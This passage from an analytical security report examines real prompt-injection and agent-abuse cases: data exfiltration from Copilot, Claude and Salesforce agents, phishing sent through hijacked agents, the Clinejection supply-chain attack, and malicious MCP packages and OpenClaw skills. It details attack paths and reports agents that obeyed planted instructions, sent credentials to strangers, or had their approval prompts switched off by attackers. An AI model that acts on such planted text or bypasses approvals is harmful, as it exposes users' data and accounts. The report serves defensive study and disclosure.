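Salesforce acknowledged the injection problem in PipeLeak but pointed out that customers can require human approval. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent and that the default settings were insecure. Capsule is right about the defaults, since many customers never change them. Its objection to manual approval is weaker, because a company could require approval only for emails to unfamiliar addresses, which should be rare enough for people to read the prompts. It is unclear how far Salesforce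 changed the product. TechTarget writes that it "addressed the issue", while CSO Online reports only that it acknowledged the problem and pointed to optional controls.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer office tasks, could email its own user without asking, a permission that looks harmless. Willison explains that these emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening one sent data out. The agent could also create links that let anyone download a file from OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, without a login. An image request carries only a short text, but that was enough to leak such a link and give the attacker the whole file.

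### A rule that almost worked

The attack on Claude's web-fetching tool is interesting because Anthropic had designed the tool to prevent data theft. Like Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, Claude was not allowed to open a web address it had written itself, no matter how persuasive the instruction was.

In September 2025, Willison tested the rule in the consumer version of Claude and concluded that the tool could not be used to send out stolen data. But the rule also let Claude open links that appeared on pages it had already fetched, and in 2026 Ayush Paul found that this exception was enough to leak data. If an attacker's page offers many links, Claude's choice of link passes information to the attacker's server, and the next page can offer further choices. Claude never composed an address, but the series of links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

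Anthropic's documentation had mentioned the exception and a "residual risk". An analyst could in principle have found the path from the documentation alone, by asking whether a choice among an attacker's links can convey information. Willison, who has written about such attacks for years, did not spot it. This is a good reason to have people attack real products as well as study their designs. Anthropic closed the path by removing the exception. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally.

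The original rule still blocked most of the obvious ways to steal data, and the repair made it stricter without retraining the model. This supports the argument for firm limits on outbound channels, provided they cover addresses from untrusted pages.

### Permitted servers that pass data on

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past a list of permitted servers by using a server on the list. The same weakness appears in products from other companies, all described by Willison:

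- Superhuman, an email program, could load images from the Google site that also hosts Google Forms. A hostile email made its assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to a form belonging to the attacker.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. The attacker's instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files there.
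- Google's coding program Antigravity permitted a public site on which anyone can record incoming web requests.
- Salesforce's list still included a site whose registration had expired. The researchers behind ForcedLeak registered it themselves and received the data.

Such a list identifies who runs a server, but a large service may have millions of accounts, and some services forward requests to any address. To be safe, the list would have to exclude every server that lets a stranger receive data, including many useful ones. For Claude Cowork, checking whose account the agent was using would have been more effective than checking the server.

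Repairing one path therefore often leaves others open. On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, which, as with EchoLeak, the target did not have to open. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, a security company whose site also carries Ravia's account of EchoLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the outbound channels as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code's sandbox was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to do so. Microsoft repaired the three paths on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks.

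Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes an attack that went beyond a single theft. It began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send Copilot further requests, read its answers and decide what to ask next. Few earlier attacks had used prompts to reach this stage of the kill chain, known as command and control. This ongoing control makes theft more efficient, because the attacker doesn't have to guess in advance which files are worth taking.

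PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports a similar result, with mail, SharePoint files and chat history within reach. But the commands came through a malicious skill, so the attack requires the victim to have an add-on from the attacker, a stronger assumption than receiving an email.

### What a successful demonstration proves

A working demonstration proves that a complete attack path existed in a real product on a particular date. In EchoLeak, the path ran from an outside attacker's email to the attacker's server, through every filter Microsoft had in place.

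A disclosure does not show how often the attack worked. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a researcher who tries it 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can record that success on video. Another attack might succeed every time, and its video would look the same. Comparing them requires the number of attempts, which Varonis, for example, does not give. The success rate matters less for email, where an attacker can easily make many attempts, than for SearchLeak, where each attempt needs a person to click.

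Cato said it knew of no real attacks on the ReLeak paths, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because a security company sees little of what happens inside Microsoft's service. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence for the reason already given, but even Microsoft would have had to pick out stolen data among ordinary requests to Teams. Attackers could have used the EchoLeak path for about four months after Aim Labs found it, and for an unknown time before that. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

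A demonstration also provides no evidence of losses, because the data goes to the researchers. This is easy to miss. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported the ReLeak research under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The OECD's AI-written entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) treats Capsule's demonstrations as realised harm.

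### Who looks for flaws and who publishes them

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published at least six disclosures about data theft through Microsoft's Copilot products. This doesn't mean that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Researchers choose their targets, and a flaw in Copilot brings them more attention than the same flaw in an obscure product, because Copilot is widely used and has access to valuable data. They also rarely publish their failed attempts, whereas the organisers of the Gray Swan contest recorded failures as well as successes.

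Counts over time have the same problem. Willison describes how the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on flaws in AI tools in August 2025. That month's peak in disclosures reflected his schedule, not a sudden decline in security. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four disclosures in about ten days of July 2026, but that cluster may also be a matter of timing.

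Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, including Varonis, Cato and PromptArmor. Varonis ends its SearchLeak report by offering a product demonstration. These companies benefit from alarm, which probably affects which flaws they look for and how they describe the consequences. But their commercial interest is a poor reason to doubt that the flaws existed. Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak, ShareLeak and SearchLeak and fixed them, and it had nothing to gain from admitting to flaws that didn't exist. Paul and Rehberger found flaws of the same kind.

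The makers of the agents have the opposite incentive. Salesforce used the phrase "configuration-specific", which shifts part of the responsibility to customers. Google told one researcher that a leak through images in Antigravity was intended behaviour, and it listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that did not qualify for a reward. Researchers who expect no payment may study other products instead. Anthropic's reply to Paul also implies that vendors find flaws they have not made public, so published disclosures are incomplete even for the products that researchers study most.

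Repairs on the vendor's servers also make attacks harder to reproduce. When a program runs on the user's own computer, another researcher can often install the old version and repeat the attack years later, but nobody outside Microsoft can do that with the Copilot of early 2025. Reddy and Gujral had to work from published accounts. They planned to build an imitation for further experiments, but it would not have Microsoft's filters. Disclosures usually appear after the repair, so independent researchers can rarely test the product while it is still vulnerable. Repairing the servers protects every customer at once, which clearly matters more than measuring a success rate, but it means that confirmation has to come from the vendor.

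### Severity scores

ShareLeak scored 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of vulnerabilities. Severity scores don't measure damage, though news reports often present them as if they did. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the ratings behind ShareLeak's score, so the calculation can be reproduced.

CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for ease of exploitation and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. ShareLeak has a high impact on confidentiality and none on anything else:

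Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

An attacker can reach it over a network (0.85), without special conditions (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without any action by a user (0.85):

Ease of exploitation = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If a user had to click something, the last factor would be 0.62 and the score 6.5.

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per success. The score doesn't account for how many companies use Copilot Studio, what their records are worth, or whether anyone has attacked them. Its closest equivalent to a success rate is a choice between low and high complexity, which is too crude for a model that follows a planted instruction on some runs but not others.

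ShareLeak's adjusted score, which takes into account later information such as the official repair and the lack of proven exploit code, is still 6.5. Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited and rates its severity "critical", one step above the "high" that corresponds to 7.5 on CVSS.

STAR Labs also gives an EPSS score for ShareLeak, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit the vulnerability within the next 30 days. The score was 1.4% in August 2026, but it is hard to interpret because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers.

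A flaw with no severity score can also be dangerous. PipeLeak could extract customer records in bulk, but CSO Online reports that it did not qualify for a CVE number.

Constantin describes a flaw, disclosed in July 2026, in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. It let another browser extension fake a user's click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity high by default and critical for users who let Claude act without asking. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how many of those users had installed a malicious extension.

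## Demonstrations on live products: phishing sent in a trusted name

Unlike data theft, phishing works only if the recipient believes the message. Most phishing messages contain suspicious details, such as an unfamiliar address or a mention of an account the recipient doesn't have. A message from a colleague's hijacked agent may contain none of these.

Because the message comes from the colleague's real account, it passes sender authentication. A receiving mail server normally checks whether the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @) has authorised the server that sent the message, and whether the message carries a valid digital signature. These checks make it harder to forge a company's address, but they can't detect that the company's own agent is following a stranger's instructions, because the company's server did send the message. The agent can also read the colleague's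 mail and calendar, so it can mention details such as a meeting the next day.

Criminals have long gained the same advantages through lateral phishing, in which they take over an employee's account and send phishing messages from it. An attacker can send such messages through an agent without having the account's password.

### Messages from a company's support address

Customers also trust a company's support address, and many companies now have AI agents that write from it. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented research on such agents at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes one company's chatbot that could continue a conversation by email. The chatbot did not check whether an email really came from its named sender, so an attacker who posed as a customer could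 make it send that customer a phishing message from the support address.

Ordinary software can do the missing check before the model sees the email. The check has to cover the address the agent acts on, because in another attack the mail system verified one address and the agent looked up the account for a different one.

The findings in the talk earned over $50,000 in bounties within a few weekends. That total also covers flaws that exposed customers' data or let an attacker act on their accounts, so it is a poor measure of the phishing flaw's value. Bounties are good evidence that companies accepted the flaws as real, but not that any customer lost money. They may also understate the phishing risk because, according to Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, most security teams would not treat a flaw as urgent if it only let an attacker make a chatbot email the attacker's text.

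Some findings also weaken the case for human approval as a defence. An email can contain one text for the employee who reads it on screen and another for the agent, so an employee who approves the agent's draft may not know what request the agent was responding to.

### An agent that receives phishing

Companies also use agents to sort and answer incoming mail, so agents now receive phishing emails. In June 2026, Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* tested how an agent running in OpenClaw handled four of them. The agent's Gmail inbox contained invented but realistic business mail. Varonis used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as the language models and wrote two sets of instructions. One covered only productivity, and the other also told the agent to be wary of phishing and verify senders.

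| Phishing email | Productivity instructions only | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team lead, needs credentials to deal with an urgent fault | Sent cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins | Sent them too |
| A colleague working from home needs this week's customer export | Sent records of 247 business customers | Sent them too |
| An offer of a $100 gift card | Opened the link and entered made-up credentials before recognising the page as phishing | Refused at once |
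| A timesheet app asks for access to the Google account | Investigated the app and refused | Refused too |

The agent was good at spotting technical tricks. It worked out where the timesheet app's login request led and stopped before granting access. It also kept its real credentials from the gift card site, but it emailed real credentials to a stranger who claimed to be Dan. An attacker could use the contact details and contract dates in the customer export for further phishing, by writing to each customer about a real contract.

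Varonis distinguishes "agent phishing", a plausible request through a normal channel, from indirect prompt injection, which it describes as instructions embedded in data. The email from "Dan" also fits the broader definition of indirect prompt injection, but the distinction is useful for choosing a defence. A filter that looks for planted commands is unlikely to catch a polite request for a spreadsheet. Sender authentication wouldn't have helped either, because "Dan" wrote from a genuine Gmail account. The agent needed to compare that address with Dan's work address.

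Four emails, two sets of instructions and two models make 16 combinations. Varonis doesn't give a full breakdown by model or say how often it repeated each test, so the results show that the agent can fail but not how often it does. The company writes that the safety instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates", but it gives no rates, and the instructions changed the outcome for only one of the four emails. It also concludes that agents are worse than people at judging social requests, but it didn't test people on the same emails.

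Varonis warns that a hijacked agent can become a "phishing proxy" that writes to colleagues from a trusted account. The simplest control it suggests, a ban on writing to new addresses, would leave most colleagues exposed, as would Meta's limit to trusted recipients. If an attacker hijacks the real Dan's assistant, the request for credentials will come from Dan's real address, so comparing addresses will no longer reveal the attack. Varonis also suggests requiring human approval before an agent forwards any credentials, which would still help because it applies whoever is asking.

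### Phishing that lets in an attacker's agent

An attacker can also use phishing to trick an employee into letting in the attacker's own agent. The attack then deceives a person first, and training the model to resist planted text helps little because the agent works for the attacker from the start.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1 ChatGPT Cross-Site Agent Forgery* describes a flaw in the builder for ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which can work across a user's mail, files and chat. An attacker could put a description of an agent into a link to the genuine ChatGPT site. If a logged-in employee clicked the link, the builder created and started the agent with no further input. The attack worked only if the employee had access to the builder and had already connected ChatGPT to at least one service, such as Outlook or Teams.

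The builder didn't confirm that the employee wanted to carry out the instructions in the link, and it let those instructions switch off the approvals normally required before actions such as sending mail.

In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2 The Autonomous Insider*, the finished agent checked the victim's mailbox for new instructions every five minutes. The researchers had it map the victim's colleagues, projects and recurring meetings, then send a Teams message in the victim's name asking colleagues to confirm their logins for a new sign-on system. The message linked to a fake Microsoft login page. The researchers also tested a request to approve a payment of $242,500. Zenity Labs doesn't report how recipients responded.

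Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. Fadilpašić (2026) covered it on July 24 in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*.

A similar attack, disclosed in November, targets Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage logins and permissions. Entra can now give AI agents their own identities. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) notes that the new system closely follows the one for ordinary applications and can be abused in many of the same ways.

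Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, describes how an attacker prepares a template for agents, called a blueprint, and sends an employee a link to Microsoft's genuine consent screen. If the employee approves, the attacker can create up to 250 agent identities in the company's cloud without stealing a password. An ordinary employee can pass on only their own permissions, but an administrator can approve access for the whole organisation. In Proofpoint's experiment, an agent accessed information about users and groups, and Entra did not display the user permissions the agent had inherited from the blueprint. Proofpoint had warned Microsoft before publishing and had no evidence that criminals had used the technique.

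Even 250 agents can read only what the permissions in the consent allow, so the extra identities probably matter mainly because the company has more of them to find and remove. Blueprints from honest suppliers also carry a risk. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent based on it, including those in other organisations. One break-in at a supplier could therefore expose many customers.

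OpenAI could block the attack path by fixing its builder. But BluePhishing relies mostly on Entra working as designed, so companies have to restrict who may approve outside blueprints and watch for new agents. Antipov reports that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which would give attackers more opportunities.

### How people respond to a trusted sender

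The best evidence on real lateral phishing predates AI agents. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018. They found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts, and estimated that over 11% of attackers took over at least one more employee's account. Of the randomly sampled organisations, 14% had at least one incident in seven months.

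The 11% is a rate per attacker, not per message, and most attackers wrote to many people. In the reported attacks on which the team based its detection software, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing to 25 or more people. If each attacker wrote to 100 people, a success rate of only 0.12% per recipient would produce the 11%:

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^100 ≈ 0.11

The rate was probably this low partly because few attackers put much effort into their messages. Only 7% of attacks used targeted messages, and most relied on a generic story about a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Attackers can use an agent to tailor every message with little extra effort, so attacks through agents may well be more personal than those of 2018.

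Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing to about 9,000 employees of a large university. Emails written by language models worked as well as those written by communications professionals. One of the most effective scenarios simulated an email from a supervisor's hijacked account. In a scenario based on current events at the university, the AI-written emails did significantly better than the human-written ones.

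The researchers also questioned 34 people who had entered data after receiving a simulated email. The sender's identity, the message's apparent relevance and a sense of urgency were important in their decisions. An agent inside a colleague's mailbox can already write under that colleague's name and can find out what is relevant to the recipient.

A smaller trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), tested four types of email on 101 recruited participants and published the click rates. They were 12% for old scam emails from online databases, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The comparison between AI and human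 experts is therefore imprecise, but chance does not easily explain the gap between 12% and 54%.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written emails. People found an email less suspicious the more personal it was (a rank correlation of −0.49) and the more credible its sender seemed (−0.44). These correlations fit the other results, but they come from only 35 emails, and ratings are weaker evidence than clicks.

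### From a phishing message to a loss

In the invented office example, two hijacked assistants sent 30 phishing messages between them. These studies give very different estimates of what would happen next:

| Assumption | Rate per message | Expected result of 30 messages |
|---|---|---|
| People click as often as on old scam emails | 12% | 3.6 clicks |
| People click as often as on personalised AI emails | 54% | 16 clicks |
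| As above, and 7.42% of those who click become victims of fraud | 4% | 1.2 victims |
| Messages work as well as lateral phishing did in 2018, with 100 recipients per attacker | 0.12% | 0.04 accounts taken over |

The 7.42% comes from a study by Oest and colleagues, which Bethany and colleagues cite. The study found that at least that share of visitors to phishing sites gave up their credentials and later experienced fraudulent transactions. The estimates are rough because they multiply rates from different groups of people, and the 2018 figure is a minimum. Still, the results range from 16 clicks to a small chance of losing one account, so a click rate alone is a poor guide to damage.

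Bethany and colleagues describe a real lateral phishing incident at the same university that affected only seven accounts. Dealing with it still took more than 2,000 hours of work and cost an estimated $73,500.

Agents should be able to write phishing as well as professionals, as AI did in the 2024 trials, especially since current models are much more capable than those tested. Personal messages from a credible sender should also keep their advantage, though its size is uncertain. The 54% figure is most relevant to attacks like the one on ChatGPT's builder, where the attacker only needed a click on the first link. It is less useful for predicting how colleagues would respond to the agent's own messages, because that trial compared kinds of email, not senders.

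The 11% figure also needs to be interpreted carefully, because it describes people who controlled an account directly. Some of them replied to recipients who asked whether a message was genuine, then deleted the evidence. An agent that follows one planted email probably won't do either, but one that takes new orders every five minutes could do both.

There is no figure for the share of people who act on a message that a hijacked agent has written from its user's mail and sent from its user's account. CAISI tested whether hijacked agents would send phishing emails, and DeepSeek's models did so in its simulation, but no people received those emails. A company could measure the share with a phishing exercise like the university's. Some staff would get agent-written messages from an outside address and others from a colleague's account, and half of each group would get messages that include details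 from the colleague's mail. Comparing the four resulting groups would separate the effect of the address from the effect of the details.

The exercise should count how many people click, how many enter a password and how many report the message. Users had reported 1,694 of the 1,902 emails in Ho and colleagues' collection, and one early report can let a company block a link before most recipients open it.

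## Case reports: malware and stolen credentials spread through agents

In February 2026, an attacker published an altered version of Cline, an AI coding agent, that installed a second agent on users' machines. The attacker had very probably got the credential to publish it by hijacking a third agent, which Cline's developers used to sort bug reports.

### From a bug report to an altered package

Programmers use Cline inside a code editor or from the command line. The command-line version comes from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Users report bugs by opening an "issue" on GitHub. On December 21, 2025, the developers set up an agent running on Claude to read and answer each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger this agent, which could run shell commands.

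Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how a single issue could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing credentials:

1. A stranger opens an issue with a title that tells the agent to install a software package the stranger controls.
2. The agent installs it, and the package runs the stranger's code on the temporary machine where GitHub runs the agent.
3. That code tampers with a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to save time.
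4. Another job, which publishes a test version of Cline every night, loads the altered files and runs the stranger's code. This job has the publishing credentials, so the code can send them out.
5. The stranger uses a credential to publish software under Cline's name. The credentials for test versions also work for ordinary releases.

The developers had prevented the agent from changing Cline's code, and as Willison explains, its job had no access to the publishing credentials. But that job shared the cache with a job that did. An analyst graphing the attacker's reach would have had to include the path through the cache, which is easy to miss because the agent's job had no reason to use the cache.

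Khan tried the planted instruction on a copy of the repository, and the agent followed it every time, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan contest. Khan's result is compatible with the contest result because installing a missing tool is a normal part of a coding agent's work.

The attack lasted about seven weeks. The January 28 entry comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), which reconstructs events from public archives of GitHub activity.

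| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer, then or to three later messages | Khan |
| January 2 | Khan tests the attack on a copy of the repository that anyone can see | Bargury |
| January 28 | An unknown account opens an issue with planted instructions in Cline's real repository | Bargury |
| January 31 to February 3 | The nightly publishing job fails in an unusual way | Khan |
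| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm credential | Cline |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials | Khan |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials | Khan |
| February 17 | Someone uses the remaining npm credential to publish the altered package | Cline |

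The altered Cline package contained the same program as the previous version, plus an instruction to install the agent program OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the package 14 minutes after it appeared. The package stayed online for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

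Cline had several chances to prevent this. It ignored Khan for more than five weeks, and after deleting the wrong credential, it relied on an npm management page that showed no active credentials. The February 10 warning was right about npm, but Cline answered with an assurance that turned out to be false. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, adds that the developers already had a safer way of publishing, which ties each release to their automated pipeline, but apparently never switched off the old method. Switching it off would have made the stolen credential useless.

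### How strong the link to the agent is

Khan could not tell whether the attacker had come in through the agent, but called that the most obvious path. Bargury's reconstruction, made with help from an AI tool built on Claude Code, supplies most of the missing evidence. Bargury recovered the text of the January 28 issue, which is no longer on GitHub. The instruction in its title closely followed one from Khan's public tests. The account that opened the issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's automation service. The account closed the issue five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error".

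The archives show what the account planted but not what the agent did next. The script that the planted package would have run is no longer on GitHub. Bargury reports failing to recover it in one place but lists it as recovered in another. Neither Bargury nor Cline has published the agent's log from that morning or a record of the credentials being sent out.

The argument therefore depends on the order of events. Unusual failures in the publishing job began three days after the planted issue, and Khan recognised them as typical traces of a known tool for tampering with the cache. The anonymous message and the use of a real credential came afterwards. The attacker could have got in another way, but then a second intruder would have had to tamper with the same cache in the same week. The agent is by far the most likely entry point. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says an unknown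 actor "reportedly" exploited it, which is about the right degree of caution.

Who published the package is less certain. Bargury is highly confident that the same person was behind both the issue and the release, but nothing in the archives connects the account to the release. The account's owner is unknown, and Khan denies any connection with the account.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. A day before the attack on Cline, the same account probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. The payload was harmless, which fits this theory. So does the anonymous warning, if the same person sent it. But a legitimate bounty hunter would not install software on strangers' machines.

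This break-in depended on the agent, because without it the issue would have been only text on a web page. But this kind of theft doesn't require an agent, and at New Relic the same account had tried to exploit an ordinary injection flaw that involved no AI. Other projects may have been exposed in the same way as Cline. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (June 2026) reported that the Anthropic software Cline had used to run Claude on GitHub could expose credentials when the agent processed untrusted content.

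### Four thousand downloads

The case became widely known through *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) by grith, which sells a security product for coding agents. The headline refers to compromised machines, but the text refers to downloads. LWN relayed the story under the same title (2026) and gave the figure as "4,000 installations".

Download counts are a poor measure of how many machines were affected. An automated build system may download the same package on every run, and security scanners download packages without using them. But a company may download one copy and install it on many computers. The number of affected machines could be lower or higher than 4,000, though lower seems more likely.

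The figure of 4,000 is also close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate counts 418,545 downloads in the 30 days to February 17, or about 4,650 every eight hours, so the figure mostly reflects how long the package was online.

Some of these downloads led to installations. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Microsoft's security researchers, who noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This is better evidence than the download count because it concerns OpenClaw itself, but it doesn't include a number.

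Security companies disagree about what OpenClaw could do once installed. Likhith calls it a persistent foothold, because its background service has broad access to the machine and survives a restart. Plate replies that the altered package never installed or started that service, and considers the attack closer to a prank. Plate has the better argument. Likhith also cites a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected only older versions, and the package installed the newest one. A reader on LWN points out that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model.

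Cline's account is more accurate than the headline, but its claim that "no malicious code was delivered" understates the problem. OpenClaw isn't malware, yet the package installed it without the owner's consent. In the vulnerability database OSV, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low, while *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same release as malicious code.

The confirmed losses are one stolen npm credential and an unknown number of unwanted installations. Grith writes that the attacker also took the credentials for Cline's editor extension, but nobody used them, and Cline replaced them on February 9. Cline says that nobody accessed user data. This conclusion is reasonable given the contents of the package, which other companies also examined, but Cline could not inspect its users' machines.

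The damage was small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program. The same credential would also have let the attacker publish a password stealer.

### An add-on that copied every email

The attacker in the Cline case had to trick a model, but the maker of a malicious add-on doesn't.

In September 2025, the security company Koi found malicious code in an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the mail service Postmark using the Model Context Protocol. From version 1.0.16 on, the package secretly sent a copy of every message to an address belonging to its developer. The agent had no way to notice, since the tool still sent each email as usual.

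Postmark confirmed that the package was an imitation and that its own service was unaffected. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which draws on Google's open-source security team, describes the same hidden copying.

This theft did not require an agent, since an ordinary program that sent its mail through the same code would have leaked the same messages. Agents made the theft easier because their users were looking for add-ons of this kind, and because an agent can send many emails without a person checking each one.

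Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day. It assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads represent active users, that each of these 300 users is a separate organisation, and that each organisation accounts for 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork and gives no evidence for the 20%.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and the malicious version on September 17. These dates don't fit Koi's description of a package that had become part of developers' daily routine over 15 harmless versions, or its warning of mail leaking for months. Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* reports 1,643 downloads in total. Few companies can have depended on a two-day-old package, so there were probably far fewer than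 300 victims.

The package certainly contained malicious code. Postmark also writes that the package was stealing users' emails, but it names no victims and gives no figures. Postmark may be able to find a figure, since the hidden copies would normally have passed through its servers. For now, the theft of mail is confirmed, but the amount is unknown.

### Harmful skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw users extend their agents with skills from the ClawHub marketplace. In early February 2026, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 apparently belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

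A typical ClawHavoc skill posed as a cryptocurrency tracker or a tool for summarising videos. Its documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Three of the skills outside the campaign also used a fake installer, so 338 of the 341 depended on somebody running a separate program. In the other three, the harm came from the skill itself. Two opened a back door while running an ordinary search, and one, disguised as a weather tool, sent out the file that stored the agent's credentials.

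Whether the agent was necessary depends on who ran the installer. In Koi's account, the user follows the instructions, and the marketplace is just a convenient place to find victims. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes agents carrying out the steps. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, on a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked both developers and agents. None of these accounts gives the share of infections that happened each way.

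*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. But it identified one advantage for the attacker. A skill runs while the agent is busy with a user's task, so reading a password file can look like part of logging in, and running a strange program can look like setting up a helper.

A few skills carried out attacks that depended on the agent. *MalSkillBench* describes one that the user had to activate only once for every later agent session to fetch and run the attacker's code. Unit 42 found a financial advice skill that made the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. Another skill got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, in preparation for a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. These last two schemes would not work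 in this form without agents that give advice or make payments.

Both were among five harmful skills that ClawHub's new automatic screening failed to block between February and May 2026. The publisher of another skill built it so that scanners would skip the malicious part. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Counts of malicious skills vary widely:

- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.
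- Koi's own count had risen to 824 by February 16, when ClawHub offered over 10,700 skills.
- *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

The twelve accounts are more informative than the total number of malicious skills, because publishing a skill required only a short file and an account more than a week old, so a few people could upload hundreds of near-copies. The percentages are no more reliable than the totals. *SKILLLITE* cites Cisco for more than 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the marketplace, while Koi's similar count is less than 8%. Cisco's figures imply a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, so Cisco probably used an earlier count of the skills on ClawHub.

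None of these counts includes victims. Download numbers are no substitute for a victim count, because the security company Trellix found that attackers had used botnets to inflate the downloads of their own skills. Researchers have confirmed that the skills delivered working malware, and Unit 42 found that one of the servers behind them was still active more than three months after the first reports. Some people must have lost passwords or cryptocurrency, but the accounts don't establish how many people did or how much they lost.

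Unit 42's report is not fully independent of Koi's, because Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's product. But ClawHub took the early findings seriously enough to introduce screening.

### Malware that put the victim's agent to work

Nx is a set of tools for building and managing large software projects. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, explains that attackers stole the Nx npm credential through an injection flaw in an automated GitHub job. On August 26, 2025, they used it to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages over four hours. The break-in did not involve an AI agent.

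The malware collected passwords and access tokens from each victim's machine and posted them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also checked for three coding agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It instructed any it found to list files that might contain secrets, with the usual permission prompts switched off.

The malware was already running with the victim's permissions and could give the agent instructions exactly as the victim would, so this was not indirect prompt injection. As with SearchLeak, a design like CaMeL would not have helped.

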